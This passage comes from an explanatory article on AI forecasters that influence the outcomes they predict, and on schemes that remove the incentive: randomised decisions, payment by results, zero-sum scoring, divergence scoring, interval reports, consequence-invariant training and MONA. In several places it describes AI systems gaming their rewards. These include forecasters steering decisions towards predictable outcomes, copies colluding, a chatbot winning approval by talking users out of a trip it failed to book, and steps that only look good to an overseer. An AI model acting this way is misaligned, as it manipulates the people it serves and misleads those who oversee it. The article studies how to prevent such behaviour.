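The probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by changing the company's choice. In the example, an honest report now scores −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375, while reporting 20% for the new product scores −0.34 − 0.1875 = −0.5275.

The drawback is that the company must sometimes launch the worse product. If it does so 1% of the time, it has to multiply the expert's score by 100 in those cases, so her reward depends heavily on rare launches. It also has to know the exact probability of choosing each product. Hudson points out that the rarer an action is, the more training data the method needs, and that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action with any probability, however small. For example, a hospital would not withdraw life support from one patient in a thousand to get honest predictions from its AI.

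### Paying for results

A company could also accept that its expert will influence its decision, and pay her in a way that makes her want the same outcome it does. Oesterheld and Conitzer studied this approach in 2020. The expert effectively chooses the action, and her reward is proportional to the company's benefit from it. If the company pays her 1 when the launched product succeeds, she expects 0.5 from the new product and 0.25 from the old one, so she wants the company to launch the new one.

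This payment gives her no reason to report accurate probabilities. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would lead to the same launch as 50% and 25%, and earn her the same amount. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worthwhile. The expert's reward becomes

benefit + Δ × accuracy score,

where the accuracy score lies between 0 and 1, and Δ is smaller than the gap in expected benefit between any two actions. The gap here is 0.25, so the company could set Δ at 0.2 and use 1 minus the squared error as the accuracy score. An honest forecast of 50% for the new product then earns 0.65, compared with about 0.62 for a forecast of 90%. The most she could earn by steering the company to the old product is about 0.41. If the two products had a 50% and a 49% chance of success, though, Δ would have to be below 0.01, and the incentive for accuracy would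 be very weak.

A bigger problem is that the company must quantify what it wants, which is easy for one product but hard for a general assistant, whose advice can affect almost anything its users care about. Hudson adds that payment by results can fail if an outcome changes what people want or their ability to report it honestly. Williams and colleagues' chatbot earned approval in a similar way, by talking simulated users out of a trip it had failed to book.

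### Making forecasters compete

Hudson avoids both random decisions and payment by results by asking at least two experts for conditional forecasts and scoring them against each other:

expert's score = her accuracy − average accuracy of the other experts.

Accuracy here means any proper score that treats outcomes alike, applied to the forecast for the action the company took. The experts' scores add up to zero. If the company takes an action that is easier to predict, accuracy rises by the same amount for every expert who forecasts it correctly, so none of them gains an advantage over the others.

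In Hudson's main version, the company believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each action. Suppose both experts falsely say the new product has a 20% chance of success. The company then launches the old product, and both score zero. If one expert had instead reported the true 50%, the company would have launched the new product, and she would have scored 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If one expert says the old product has a 60% chance, the company launches it, and she scores about −0.12 against a rival who honestly reported 25%.

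Hudson proves that this holds in general when all the experts know the true probabilities. An equilibrium is a situation in which no expert can gain by changing only her own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the company takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and every expert forecasts that action correctly. Forecasts for the other actions may still be wrong, since nobody tests them. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat actions, outcomes and experts alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this.

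Believing the most favourable forecast can be hard when experts disagree, because it means ignoring the more pessimistic ones. Averaging the forecasts also works with two experts but can fail with more. Suppose six experts all lie, saying that the new product has no chance and the old one has 25%. Even if one expert changed her forecasts to 100% for the new product and 0% for the old, the averages would be about 17% and 21%. No expert can change the decision alone, so none has a reason to correct the lie.

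The number of actions is less of an obstacle. A decision-maker could search 1,000 actions in about ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting the list in half and asking which half contains the best action. If another expert first predicts which action will win, one comparison is enough.

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured actions with good forecasts. Hudson designed the training to account for how each forecast affected the decision, so ordinary accuracy training rewarded steering the decision. Models given ordinary accuracy training became the most accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.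 With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving.

Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. It worked best when the rival forecasts came from the same network with different parts randomly switched off. Steering then fell faster and further than when Hudson only removed the reward for it. This is encouraging, but a network competing with itself is a weak test of how the method would work with experts who know different things.

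Differences in knowledge can bring back the incentive to steer the decision. Suppose both experts know that the new product has a 50% chance. One also knows that the old product has a 40% chance, while the other wrongly puts it at 10%. If both report what they believe, the company launches the new product and they both score zero. But if the better-informed expert says 51% for the old product, the company launches that one instead. Her forecast is off by 11 points and her rival's by 30, so she scores about 0.08. She gains by steering the company towards the product she knows more about, even though it is the worse choice. Hudson's theorem rules out this situation by assumption, and Hudson leaves differing information to future work.

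The experts have less reason to collude because their scores add up to zero whatever they agree to say, and each can gain by breaking the agreement. This protection is weaker if the experts are copies of one AI, because copies that always give identical answers score zero whether they are right or wrong. Training can still reward honesty if each update treats the other copy's answer as fixed, as in Hudson's experiments. But an AI that expected its copy to reason exactly as it did would see no benefit in being honest. Competition also can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

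### Removing predictability from the score

An ordinary accuracy score penalises forecasters for randomness in the outcome as well as for errors in their stated probabilities, so they can improve their score by steering towards a more predictable outcome. Boeken and colleagues propose penalising only the errors, measured by what statisticians call the divergence. A forecaster who gives the correct probabilities then receives the best possible score, however predictable the outcome is.

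For the biased coin, the exaggerated forecast of 83.3% has a misfit of 0.0044 and the stable forecast of 75% has none, so the stable forecast now scores best. In the bank example, announcing that a run is certain has a misfit of about 0.003, while honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have none. This scoring removes the AI's incentive to misreport or to favor a run, but gives it no incentive to avoid one.

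Nobody can observe the true chance directly, so it has to be estimated from several comparable cases that received the same forecast. If the event happened in a fraction m of n cases, and the forecast was f, the estimate is

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in m, so the estimated misfit equals the true misfit on average, even when n is only 2. Suppose the forecast is 50% and there are two cases. If the event happens in exactly one, the estimate is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If it happens in both or neither, the estimate is 0.25. When the true chance is 50%, the two estimates are equally likely and average zero. With so few cases, a single estimate is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good, but the incentive for honesty depends only on the average.

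The method needs at least two cases for each action, so it can't grade a forecast about a unique event. It also doesn't penalize a lie about an action that nobody takes. The expert with two products could still say that the new one has a 20% chance, and as long as she was right about the old one, she would score zero, the same as if she had told the truth.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

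If several forecasts would each prove right if made, an honest AI oracle still has to pick one. Heitzig thinks this choice is the real danger, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, using a rule that leaves it no choice about what to report.

Let f(C) be the chance of the event if readers take the set C as their answer, and let the empty set stand for no answer at all. Heitzig asks for the smallest set C that satisfies

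C = the set of all values f(C′), where C′ is any part of C.

Whether readers accept the whole set, narrow it down or disregard it, the resulting chance will still be in the set. Some such response must also be able to produce each value in the set. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists.

The answer is simple if the oracle reports only intervals. Heitzig assumes that raising a single-value forecast never lowers the outcome, that the outcome changes continuously with that forecast, and that announcing a range always produces an outcome within the range of outcomes its individual values would produce. Under these assumptions, the interval runs from the outcome without a forecast to the fixed point that someone would reach by announcing that outcome and then repeatedly announcing the latest result.

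In the earlier election example, a candidate would get 35% of the vote without a forecast, and a published forecast p would give her 0.2 + 0.5p. Applying this formula repeatedly, starting from 35%, gives 37.5%, 38.75%, 39.4% and so on, approaching 40%. The oracle therefore reports a range of 35% to 40%. Her vote share falls within that range if voters ignore the report (35%), focus on the bottom of the range (37.5%) or focus on the top (40%).

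If the bank has a 5% chance of a run before any forecast, the same calculation gives a range of 5% to 10%. If depositors were already so nervous that the chance was 70%, the range would be 70% to 90%. The calculation only requires the response function to rise throughout the range, as it does in both cases. The chance of a run before the forecast determines which fixed point the range includes, so the AI can't choose the run just because a run is easier to predict. The report can still do harm, because publishing 70% to 90% would raise the chance of a run from 70% to at least 71.8%.

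When forecasts are self-defeating, the fixed point lies inside the interval rather than at one end. On the road where a forecast of p led to traffic of 0.8 − 0.5p, traffic was 0.6 without a forecast. The smallest interval there is 50% to 60%, which contains the correct single forecast of about 53%.

People may also respond badly to vague forecasts. In one of Heitzig's examples, a startup has a 40% chance of success without a forecast, but with one its chance could settle at 10%, 80% or 90%, depending on the forecast. A wide range unsettles the founder and moves her chances back towards 40%. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set covers roughly 10% to 26% plus scattered points above that, which would be hard to use. A variant that includes every fixed point produces a range of 10% to 90%, which is easy to read but gives the founder very little information.

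The proposal is purely mathematical so far. To use it, an oracle would have to predict how people would respond to many ranges it never publishes, and only its prediction for the published range could be checked against an outcome.

### Training on a fixed record

Heitzig's design separates the model that makes predictions from the program that decides what to publish. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation in a plan to train an AI with no stake in the effects of its answers. The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a reasoner with broad starting beliefs should hold after seeing a fixed set of data. Developers never adjust the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after it gave an answer. This would rule out the selection on live performance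 that produced steering in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

The data would distinguish facts from claims. "The Earth is flat" would be recorded as something somebody said, and the predictor would have to estimate whether it was true. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the people whose words it learns from, including their goals.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. In the bank example, it would estimate the chance of a run if the system announced 10%, 60% or any other figure. A separate program would then decide what to publish, using written rules that people can audit, such as choosing the fixed point with the lowest risk of harm. The program would withhold an answer if publishing it seemed to raise the risk of a specified harm too much compared with publishing nothing. The system can therefore still influence events, but under rules that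 people set.

Bengio and colleagues call the training condition consequence-invariance. Roughly, it means that if two futures are mirror images under the starting beliefs, swapping them should make no difference. Suppose a number moves up or down by one each round, and forecasting a rise makes a rise more likely. A predictor that met the condition could not steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the condition doesn't rule out every goal.

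Even with this kind of training, a predictor might end up dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small.

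They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each of them. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors could be closely linked. A predictor that had failed to learn about one kind of psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors for that reason.

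They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. That argument is plausible but isn't a proof, and neither number can be calculated directly in practice. They also have to assume that a perfectly trained predictor would be safe behind the same guardrail. The bound doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by a lack of data.

The full system did not exist when the paper appeared in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it and leave experiments to future work. They also allow developers to add the observed results of earlier answers to the training data for a later run. A hospital that did this could still have the same problem as the cancer model, where withholding treatment produced records that seemed to justify withholding it.

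### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") is a training method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025 for AIs that act over many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive later. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of whether it is a good step towards the longer-term goal. The overseer can look ahead, but the AI gets no reward for a plan whose benefits only appear later.

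In the earlier news feed example, ten partisan articles made a reader open far more articles afterwards, so a system that planned ahead would show those ten. If the system is rewarded for each article alone, it gains no reward by starting to change the reader, because a partisan article earns 0.3 clicks at first and a balanced one earns 0.5. The drawback is that the system may also miss a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't recognise its early steps as useful.

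MONA doesn't remove the reward for influence within a single step, so the AI in the bank example would still score best by announcing that a bank run is certain. An overseer who approves each step can also be misled, so the AI might learn to propose steps that only look good.

### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Is the answer still valid once announced? | Does influence earn a reward? | What must people randomise or withhold? |
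|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Only if reading it doesn't change the outcome | No, if the automated marking is secure | Some answers, from everyone |
| Conditional forecasts with random decisions | Yes, if the conditions cover every effect of the forecast | No | The decision, with some chance of every action |
| Payment by results, with an accuracy bonus | Yes, for the chosen action, under the same condition | Yes, for results the decision-maker values | Nothing |
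| Zero-sum competition | Yes, for the chosen action, under the same condition | No, if the experts have the same information | Nothing |
| Divergence scoring | Yes, if a correct forecast exists | No, but the AI may be indifferent between good and bad fixed points | Nothing, but it needs repeated cases |
| Smallest self-consistent range | Yes, as a range | No, if training ignores which range is published | Nothing |
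| Consequence-invariant training | Yes, if the publishing program finds a fixed point | Not in training | Results of the AI's own answers, from the current training run |
| MONA | Not necessarily | Yes within a step, but not directly for later effects | Credit for later rewards |

Several of these schemes are impractical for a forecast about one national bank, because there are no repeated cases from which to estimate the misfit and no regulator would choose at random whether to rescue the bank. A newspaper could instead train a counterfactual oracle on many smaller banks, or publish a range. A company that advises thousands of customers can randomise between two reasonable recommendations with little harm, and it has enough similar cases to use divergence scoring.
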